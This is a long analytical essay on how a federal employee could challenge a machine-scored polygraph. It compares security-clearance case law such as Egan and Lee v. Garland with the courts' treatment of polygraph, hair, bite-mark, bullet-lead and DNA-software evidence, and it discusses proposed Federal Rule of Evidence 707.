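An employee of a jewellery shop would have better access to her test than someone tested in government security screening. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and applicants. One exception allows a company to give a polygraph test to an employee it reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific theft or other loss. Before acting against her, the company must have evidence other than the test, interview her about the results, and give her a copy of the examiner's conclusions, the questions and the charts. She can sue if the company breaks the law.

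The Act exempts federal, state and local government employers. A separate exemption lets the federal government test defence contractors' employees for counterintelligence purposes. Lind therefore can't use the Act in any of her four positions. In a 2020 directive, ODNI told agencies to comply with the Act, but this adds little where the Act exempts them.

A narrower law in the U.S. Code governs many of the Defense Department's counterintelligence tests. The department must notify Lind of the test and its purpose, obtain her consent, and tell her that she may consult a lawyer. It must also keep its questions relevant and continue evaluating whether its techniques are valid. The law does not require the department to give her the charts or tell her how often the test is wrong, and it does not cover the NSA's employees and applicants.

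Unlike a shop, the government needs protection from foreign intelligence services, which is a reason to treat it differently. But this need better explains why the government may test people than why it should withhold their charts from them. If the report already includes the questions and the subject has already heard them, a copy of her own breathing trace reveals little.

### Egan, Webster and Lee

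If Lind loses her appeal and goes to court, the main obstacle is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court case. The Navy had denied Thomas Egan a clearance because of undisclosed criminal convictions and problems with alcohol, according to *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, in the Yale Law Journal. He lost his job as a result. The board that hears federal employees' appeals could review the dismissal, and the Court had to decide whether the board could also review the reasons for denying the clearance.

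The Supreme Court held that an outside body could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. The Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch and commander of the armed forces, and the court concluded that these roles include deciding whom to trust with secrets. It described a clearance as a prediction about future behaviour, which outsiders without the necessary expertise can't sensibly review.

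In *Webster v. Doe*, decided later that year, a former CIA employee argued that his dismissal had violated the Constitution. The law gave the CIA's director wide discretion to dismiss staff, but the court held that judges could still hear constitutional claims. It said that denying him any court for such claims would raise a "serious constitutional question".

The D.C. Circuit's *Lee v. Garland* (2024) largely closed this opening for people who lose clearances. The FBI hired Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, in 2003. He failed a routine polygraph in 2013 and another in 2014, when the examiner thought his breathing indicated deception. The FBI revoked his clearance, and he appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered a third test in 2018. Before it began, he admitted being a source for articles about what he considered improper FBI polygraph practices. The test ended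 when he refused to say what else he had told journalists.

The committee upheld the revocation, citing deception in Lee's third test, possible deception or countermeasures in the earlier ones, his refusal to answer, and the requirement to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The FBI then dismissed him. Lee sued, alleging racial discrimination, retaliation for speaking to the press and a denial of due process. The judges assumed his allegations were true, without deciding whether they were, and ruled that the courts could not consider his claims.

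Lee's discrimination claim under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination, failed. *Egan* barred any challenge to the revocation. If he was challenging only the tests, he should have contacted an equal opportunity counsellor within 45 days of each one, and it was unclear whether a failed test alone counted as an adverse personnel action. Someone in his position would have to complain about a test before knowing whether failing it would have any consequences, and a court might then decide that they did not yet have a case.

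The D.C. Circuit distinguished *Webster* because that case concerned authority granted by a statute, while the Constitution itself gives the president control of secrets. The court applied the political question doctrine, which keeps courts out of matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress or the president. It held that Lee's constitutional claims were barred too. One of them was that the "blips" on his 2018 charts were too small to indicate deception. The judges replied, quoting *Egan*, that they could not determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error". If Lind argued that her program wrongly fails 10% of honest people, she would probably get the same answer.

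Courts can still hear a few kinds of challenge. In *Greenberg*, which the D.C. Circuit later distinguished from Lee's case, employees asked the court to stop agencies from questioning them about drugs and mental health. The court heard the claim because it concerned a method of gathering information, not the decision on any one clearance. Employees who expect to face a machine-scored polygraph might bring a similar claim before anyone fails. But the employees in *Greenberg* lost, and they had objected to revealing private facts, not to the risk of false results.

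*Title VII Challenges to Security Clearance Referrals* (Blaisdell, 2014) discusses Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI employee who won the right to challenge a colleague's report to security officials. The ruling covers reports that colleagues knew to be false and made for a discriminatory or retaliatory reason. It is of little use against a scoring algorithm, because an algorithm can be wrong about one ethnic group far more often than another without anyone intending it.

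Other courts are still working out what kind of limit *Egan* sets. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit called it a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). Courts generally apply such a limit only if the government raises it. The former DHS worker still lost, and the government will probably raise the limit whenever it matters.

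### Should courts stay out?

The case for judicial restraint rests partly on the difference in harm between wrongly removing an analyst, which may ruin a career, and wrongly keeping a spy, which may get people killed. The president's officials have to resolve doubts in favour of security, so a judge who asked whether Lind was probably loyal would be applying a different standard. A trial might also force the government to choose between explaining its suspicions in public and losing the case. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had not restricted clearance decisions or opened them to judges, so Congress could still try to do either.

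Critics read *Egan* much more narrowly. The Yale Law Journal article argues that the case was fundamentally about one statute, and that the court's broad remarks about presidential power went beyond the question before it. Singh's *National Security or Nothing to See?* opens with Lee's case and treats clearances as an area of executive overreach. If Lee's allegations were true, the FBI used the polygraph to punish him for exposing its misuse of the test, and no court could intervene.

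The argument for restraint is persuasive on whether to trust Lind, but much weaker on whether a program calculated her score correctly. Whether a sensor slipped or the agency used an unapproved version of the program is a question of fact, which a judge can answer without predicting her loyalty. Judges already handle disputes about software in criminal trials. But *Lee* bars the claim whenever the score is part of the reason for a revocation. A more realistic remedy is a reviewer inside the executive branch who has a clearance, doesn't work for the office that ran the test and has authority to set the score aside. The president could create this position by amending Executive Order 12968.

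### What an appeal against a model would need

When a human examiner scores the charts, a second examiner can read them and explain where the first went wrong. Appealing a program's score requires more material than the charts.

| What Lind would need | What it would let her check | Her access now |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical score and the cutoff | How close the result was | Doubtful, since her report need not contain either |
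| The software version and settings | Whether the agency used an approved version | Doubtful, unless they are in her file |
| Known error rates | How often the program fails truthful people, including people like her | None published for DCSA's prototypes |
| The input data | Coughs, movements, loose sensors and mistimed questions | Possible under the Privacy Act, subject to exemptions |
| A rerun | Whether the result can be reproduced and how easily it changes | No procedure provides for one |

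Error rates should exist before anyone takes the test, because the Defense Department's procedures require independent research supporting a new technique's accuracy before operational use. The under secretary for intelligence may also demand accuracy rates and confidence intervals. An appeal panel would also need to know the base rate assumed in the score. If the program made the same assumption as PolyScore, Lind's 96% would fall to 2.3% in a workforce with one spy per 1,000 employees.

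Rerunning the program can show how much a result depends on a small flaw in the data. Suppose the program that scored Lind works like PolyScore and gave her a weighted total of 3.18, which corresponds to a probability of 96%. Suppose also that she coughed during the question about foreign contacts, and that removing those seconds lowers the skin feature by 0.1. The published weight for that feature is 5.5, so the total falls by 0.55 to 2.63 and the probability falls to 93%. That is below the 95% cutoff, so the program would report no verdict.

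The panel should order several reruns. The first could use the original version of the program and the same data. It should reproduce the original score exactly, and any difference would mean that the software or the record had changed. A second could leave out any parts of the recording an expert considers faulty, provided the expert chose them without seeing how each choice affected the score. Otherwise Lind's side could keep removing seconds until she passed. A third could use the current version of the program. If a routine update turned a failure into a pass, the panel would have good reason to disregard both results.

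None of this requires publishing the program. A technical expert with a clearance could examine the features and weights in a secure room and give the panel a written opinion, while Lind received a summary. She can't be expected to find and pay for an expert, since few people have both the clearance and the skills. The agency could pay for one chosen from a list it doesn't control.

After setting a score aside, the panel would also have to decide what to do about any admissions that followed it. Lind would be no better off if the agency deleted the 96% score but kept her admission about the unreported dinners. Ignoring every admission that followed a faulty score would go too far, because someone in her position might have confessed to selling secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to disregard minor admissions that the agency obtained only because of the faulty score, and to keep serious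 ones that investigators had confirmed independently.

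## What courts and scientists have demanded of other forensic methods

In a criminal trial, Lind would probably never have to dispute the program's score, because American judges have kept most lie detector results from juries for a century. They have been much more willing to admit evidence from hairs, bullets and bite marks, some of which proved far weaker than the experts had claimed. How those mistakes were discovered helps show what an agency should prove before it scores anyone's honesty.

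### Lie detectors in the courtroom

The best-known American standard for scientific evidence comes from a case about a lie detector. James Frye confessed to killing a Washington doctor and then retracted the confession. The psychologist William Moulton Marston took Frye's blood pressure during questioning and concluded that his denial was true. Marston's test rested on the theory that lying takes conscious effort and makes the liar afraid of discovery, which raises blood pressure. The trial judge refused to let Marston testify, and the jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

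In *Frye v. United States*, the appeal court upheld the conviction. Van Orsdel (1923) wrote for the court that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted the lie-detection test at issue. Courts used this standard widely for nearly 70 years, according to EBSCO's *Frye v. United States*, and some states still use it.

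The standard is weak because its result depends on who counts as a member of the field. Polygraph examiners generally accept the polygraph, just as dentists who compare bite marks accept bite-mark evidence. Van Orsdel looked to scientists who did not earn their living from the test. If a court counted only examiners trained by the National Center for Credibility Assessment, a machine-learning polygraph might gain general acceptance as soon as the centre adopted it.

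In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the federal rules of evidence had replaced the Frye standard. Federal judges must now decide for themselves whether expert evidence is reliable. They may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. No single factor is decisive. After the ruling, some federal courts dropped their automatic bans on polygraph evidence and left the decision to trial judges, who still usually exclude it.

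The armed forces kept their ban on polygraph evidence. Military Rule of Evidence 707 excludes test results, the examiner's opinion and any mention that someone took, offered to take or refused a test. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant for Air Force investigators, challenged the rule after a urine test found methamphetamine. An Air Force polygraph examiner had seen "no deception" when he denied using drugs. Scheffer told the court-martial that he had not knowingly taken any, but the rule barred him from mentioning the polygraph to support this. In his closing argument, the prosecutor said Scheffer "lies at every opportunity he gets".

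In *United States v. Scheffer*, the Supreme Court upheld the ban on polygraph evidence in military trials by eight votes to one. Thomas (1998) reasoned that scientists and courts disagreed so much about the polygraph's reliability that the president could reasonably exclude it from every case. Only three other justices joined him in arguing that polygraph evidence would also intrude on the jury's job of deciding whom to believe.

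Scheffer pointed out that the Defense Department itself relied on the polygraph. Thomas replied that the government used it mainly to screen staff and guide investigations. These uses, he wrote, had less severe consequences than a criminal trial and did not prove the test reliable. In a separate opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy and three colleagues saw more of a contradiction between the government's wide use of polygraphs in security decisions and its argument in court that they were inaccurate.

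Both opinions are partly right. Prison is worse than losing a clearance, and a failed test is supposed to lead only to further questions. The ban also protects defendants, since prosecutors can't use a failed test either. But the department excludes the test from courts-martial, where a person could challenge it most effectively. Scheffer would have had a lawyer there and a chance to cross-examine the examiner. People can hardly challenge the test in security screening, where the department still uses it.

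### Bullet lead and hair

From the 1960s, FBI chemists compared bullets by measuring trace elements in the lead, such as antimony, arsenic and copper. If a fragment from a victim matched cartridges in a suspect's house, an examiner might testify that they probably came from the same box. William Tobin, a metallurgist, began to question such testimony after he retired from the FBI laboratory. He and his colleagues studied how factories melt lead and pack bullets, and found little support for the claim.

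The FBI then asked the National Research Council for a review. In 2004 the Council's committee found that the chemists measured the elements well but that the conclusions about boxes had no scientific basis. A single batch of lead of uniform composition could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, and one box could contain bullets from several batches. Many people unconnected to a crime could therefore own matching ammunition.

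The FBI stopped its bullet-lead comparisons in September 2005, after using them in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s. It continued to defend the chemistry, and agreed to review its examiners' old testimony only in 2007, when the *Washington Post* and the CBS programme *60 Minutes* investigated. Contactless lie detection could likewise lead to unfounded conclusions from accurate measurements.

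Hair examiners compared the colour, thickness and inner structure of two hairs under a microscope and judged by eye whether both could have come from one person. An FBI specialist testified that a hair on a rape victim's nightgown was consistent with Kirk Odom's, and a jury convicted him of the 1981 attack. DNA tests some 30 years later showed that the hair was not his, and a judge overturned the conviction in 2012.

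Press reports on three such wrongful convictions in Washington led to a joint review by the FBI, the Justice Department and two of their frequent critics, according to Contexts' *Microscopic Hair Comparison and the Sociology of Science*. The critics were the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The government identified nearly 3,000 cases from before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing the DNA in hairs.

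By April 2015, the FBI had reviewed more than 500 of the microscopic hair comparison cases. Examiners had testified against defendants at trial in 268 of them and made erroneous statements in 257 of those (96%), according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony in at least 90% of Microscopic Hair Analysis Cases*. At least 35 of these defendants were sentenced to death, and the FBI found errors in 33 of their cases, according to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. The joint press release, NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90% of Cases* (2015), reports that 26 of 28 examiners made errors in testimony or laboratory reports.

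These percentages measure how often examiners overstated their evidence, for example by claiming that a hair could have come from only one person or by inventing a probability. They do not mean that 96% of the defendants were innocent or that 96% of the matches were wrong. An earlier FBI study is a better guide to the accuracy of the matches. Researchers tested the DNA in 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had linked under the microscope, and found that 9 pairs (11%) came from different people.

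The FBI and the Justice Department promised to notify the defendants and offered new DNA tests. In federal cases, the department also agreed not to object that an appeal came too late. But the FBI's examiners had trained hundreds of state and local analysts in the same methods, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *FBI Acknowledges Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases*, and the review did not cover those analysts' cases. A mistake in the scoring rules that NCCA teaches federal polygraph examiners could spread the same way.

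### Bite marks and two kinds of validity

A bite-mark examiner, usually a dentist, compares an injury with a suspect's teeth. In Arizona, such testimony helped convict Ray Krone of murder and send him to death row. DNA evidence cleared him in 2002. But a few exonerations can't show how often a method fails.

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of leading scientists and engineers, published a report that distinguishes two kinds of validity in forensic science. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels suitable for the intended use. Validity as applied requires that, in the individual case, the examiner is capable of using the method, uses it properly, and claims no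 more for the result than the studies support.

PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis lacked foundational validity and was far from achieving it. Examiners have no sound basis for saying whose teeth made a mark if they can't agree that it is a bite. In one study, 38 certified examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and answered three basic questions, such as whether the mark was a human bite. All 38 agreed on whether there was enough evidence to form an opinion in only 4 cases, and at least 90% agreed on all three questions in only 8.

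The Justice Department said it would not follow PCAST's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit, and the FBI objected that the report set its own criteria for a good study and overlooked relevant research. Complaints that PCAST was too strict had some merit, since it gave little weight to examiners' experience. But experience improves accuracy only if examiners learn of their mistakes, and a dentist who misidentifies a biter seldom does. The polygraph examiner who had given 20,000 tests had never been shown a mistake either.

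The Defense Department's controls on polygraph examiners, such as chart reviews and supervised internships, concern only what PCAST calls validity as applied, though PCAST did not assess lie detection itself. The National Research Council's 2003 polygraph review had to rely on studies of polygraph tests about specific incidents for evidence of foundational validity.

Software makes people more likely to mistake consistency for accuracy. A scoring program would easily meet the consistency requirements that bite-mark examiners failed to meet, even if it were wrong about one truthful person in five.

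### How DNA software weighs a mixture

A clean DNA sample from one person is fairly easy to interpret. A laboratory examines about 20 sites at which people differ. Everyone has two variants at each site, one from each parent, and the equipment draws a peak for each. In a sample from a gun that three people have handled, the peaks overlap. Some variants are too faint to appear, and copying the DNA for analysis creates small false peaks. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix were written to interpret samples like this, using a method called probabilistic genotyping.

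The program tries a huge number of explanations for the peaks. Each one assumes particular variants for each contributor and a particular share of the DNA. The program predicts the peaks that this combination would produce, compares them with the real ones, and gives more weight to combinations that fit well. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the peaks if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the peaks if an unknown person contributed instead

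Suppose three pairs of variants could explain an unknown contributor's peaks at one site.

| Pair of variants | How well it explains the peaks | Share of the population with this pair |
|---|---|---|
| A (the suspect's) | 0.7 | 4% |
| B | 0.2 | 5% |
| C | 0.1 | 10% |

If the suspect contributed, the fit is 0.7. If an unknown person did, the program has to average over the pairs that person might have:

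0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10) = 0.7 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 14.6

The evidence at this site is therefore about 15 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The sites are roughly independent, so the program multiplies their ratios. Ten sites like this one would give a ratio of more than 400 billion.

A likelihood ratio plays the same role as the multiplier in Bayes' rule for lie detection, which was only 19 for the hypothetical test with 95% sensitivity and specificity. A ratio in the billions outweighs almost any base rate. But the number depends on choices inside the program. If its model of false peaks gave A a fit of 0.5 and B a fit of 0.4, the ratio for the site would fall to 10 and the total for ten sites to 10 billion, about a fortieth of the first figure. That difference hardly matters here, but a similar one could matter in a faint sample with only two or three usable sites.

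Programs can also disagree. In a New York murder case, STRmix linked a sample to the defendant, but TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. The judge excluded the STRmix evidence in 2016. PCAST accepted some of these programs only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the DNA. It asked for more studies by people other than the developers.

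### Reading the code in *State v. Pickett*

New Jersey prosecutors charged Corey Pickett and another man with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a 10-year-old girl. The Associated Press (2021) reported that samples from two guns and a ski mask were unsuitable for traditional DNA analysis, but that the TrueAllele software linked Pickett to one of the guns and the mask. His lawyers asked for the source code. Mark Perlin, a founder of Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele, said the code was a trade secret. He also estimated that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The trial judge refused the request.

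In February 2021 the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). The judges reasoned that people make mistakes when they write source code, so a court could not find that TrueAllele carried out the science correctly unless the defence had been able to examine its code. No New Jersey court had examined the program before. Cyberlaw Clinic's *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) explains that the ruling allowed a defence expert to study the code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence.

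The ruling gave this right only to defendants who can show a particular need, with support from an expert and a specific account of what they want to see. The judge must also consider how to protect the company, for example by ordering the expert to keep the code confidential.

A case from New York City supports the court's concern. A federal judge had let a defence expert read the code of the city's DNA program, and the expert found an undisclosed function that left some sites out of the calculation. But supporters of access can overstate their case, and STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs supporting Pickett contained false statements about its program.

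Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider. They could point to more than 25 cases in which courts elsewhere had considered TrueAllele's admissibility, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Several courts had also protected the code. In a later New Jersey murder case, *State v. Caneiro*, prosecutors argued that the many tests of STRmix on known samples mattered more than theoretical objections to it. The judge rejected the defence's challenge in a ruling of about 200 pages.

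The prosecutors were right that tests on known samples are the best evidence of accuracy. A laboratory can mix DNA from three volunteers in fixed proportions and see whether the program identifies the right people. But such tests may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, and an expert might find that fault by reading the code. Tests on known cases are less help with a lie detector, because good ones are scarce. Reading the code would show Lind's expert how the program had calculated her score, but even flawless code can't make up for labels that treated honest people as liars.

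### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which is unrelated to the military rule of the same number, would address a gap in the law. Federal judges must check the reliability of an AI result when an expert relies on it in testimony, but it is unclear whether they must do so when a technician who only ran the software presents the result, or when a party submits the printout by itself. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) notes the underlying difficulty that "an AI process cannot be cross-examined".

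The proposed evidence rule, as published for comment in August 2025, would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments by the end of the comment period on 16 February 2026. Civil liberties groups said prosecutors were already using AI results without experts. Other critics thought the rule unnecessary, too expensive for poorer parties, or so broad that it might cover ordinary location data.

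The committee rewrote the rule in May. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In an accompanying note, the committee lists what a judge should usually consider:

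- whether the training data represent the kind of people in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the result
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why the system works.

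The judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although good evidence of a low error rate could overcome this objection.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment because it wanted to hear from technology experts first. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026, those experts struggled to distinguish AI results from ordinary uses of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. Even if the committee revives the rule, it can't take effect for several years. In May, *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) estimated that it would take more than three.

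Rule 707 concerns trials, so it would not apply to clearance decisions. But an agency could adopt the committee's list now. Polygraph Next would have difficulty meeting the first two items, because its models are trained mainly on data from laboratory volunteers and have no published validation in real screening.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These methods did not all need the same kind of evidence to reveal their faults.

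| Method | What could reveal a mistake | Who pressed the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet lead | Data on how factories make and pack bullets | A retired FBI metallurgist |
| Hair | DNA from the same hair | Defence lawyers, journalists and the Innocence Project |
| Bite marks | DNA from the crime, or disagreement among examiners | Defence lawyers and scientists |
| DNA mixtures | Samples mixed from known people, or faults in the code | Defence experts, rival developers and scientists |
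| Lie score in screening | Rarely anything, except a confession or a spy caught by other means | Usually nobody |

The methods in the first four rows examine a physical object that someone else can examine again. DNA also behaves the same way in a test tube whether or not anyone's freedom depends on it, so results from volunteers' samples apply to crime scenes. But a frightened person's body reacts differently than it would in a harmless experiment, and researchers can't recreate the original answer because the person has now heard the question and knows the result.

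A lie also leaves no trace that everyone accepts as proof. The urine test in Scheffer's case came close, since it could show whether methamphetamine was in his body. But he said he had not knowingly taken it, and no chemical test could show whether that was true. If it was, the urine test and the polygraph were both right; otherwise, the polygraph missed a lie. Questions about espionage are just as likely to depend on what someone knew or intended.

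This difference is a reason for an agency to give little weight to a score it can't validate, just as PCAST treated missing evidence as a reason not to rely on a method. A defender of lie detection might instead conclude that it's unfair to expect DNA-style validation where nobody can provide it, but the difficulty of measuring an error rate does not make the rate any lower.

Screening also lacks an opposing expert. A judge could order Cybergenetics to open its code to Pickett's lawyers. Lind can hire an expert, but the agency may withhold the charts and the program, and *Egan* bars courts from reviewing the merits of her clearance. Defence groups helped to uncover the errors in hair testimony by looking for patterns across hundreds of cases, but most people who fail a screening test have no lawyer doing this.

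However, trials deserve limited credit for exposing unreliable forensic methods. Defence lawyers could cross-examine hair examiners for decades, yet juries kept convicting people until a better test became available. Bullet-lead evidence was discredited after an insider retired and studied how the factories worked. An opposing expert would help people in screening most if the agency also had to produce evidence the expert could challenge, such as records of how the program performed on people whose honesty the agency had established.

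### A lower standard for vetting

The agencies' strongest reply is that an adjudicator, unlike a criminal court, is predicting whether someone can be trusted with secrets, and that nobody has a right to a clearance. Waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt would mean keeping people in sensitive posts until they had done serious damage. A weak sign of danger may justify asking another question even if it could never justify a prison sentence. Spain's Interior Ministry blurred this distinction when it withdrew VeriPol because the tool lacked validity in court.

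This argument justifies acting on less certainty, but an official still needs to know how much certainty a result provides. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a test catches 80% of spies, and there is no other evidence. The table shows how good the test would have to be for three decisions, using illustrative levels of certainty.

| Decision | Certainty required | Necessary increase in the odds | Highest tolerable false positive rate |
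|---|---|---|---|
| Ask further questions | 1% | 10 times | 8% |
| Deny access | 50% | 999 times | 0.08% |
| Convict of espionage | 95% | about 19,000 times | 0.004% |

The requirement for asking further questions is almost 2,000 times easier to meet than the one for a conviction, which supports the agencies' argument. But a test that wrongly flags 25% of loyal employees would not meet even the easiest requirement, because someone it flagged would have only a 0.3% chance of being a spy. An agency that doesn't know the test's false positive rate can't tell which of these decisions, if any, the test is accurate enough to support.

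PCAST's definition requires accuracy suitable for the intended use, so the required accuracy can differ between vetting and trials. DCSA could set one limit on false positives for a second interview and a much stricter one for suspending access, then have outsiders test the program against both. If the program met only the first limit, the agency could use it to choose whom to question again, but would have to keep the score out of the file that the adjudicator reads.
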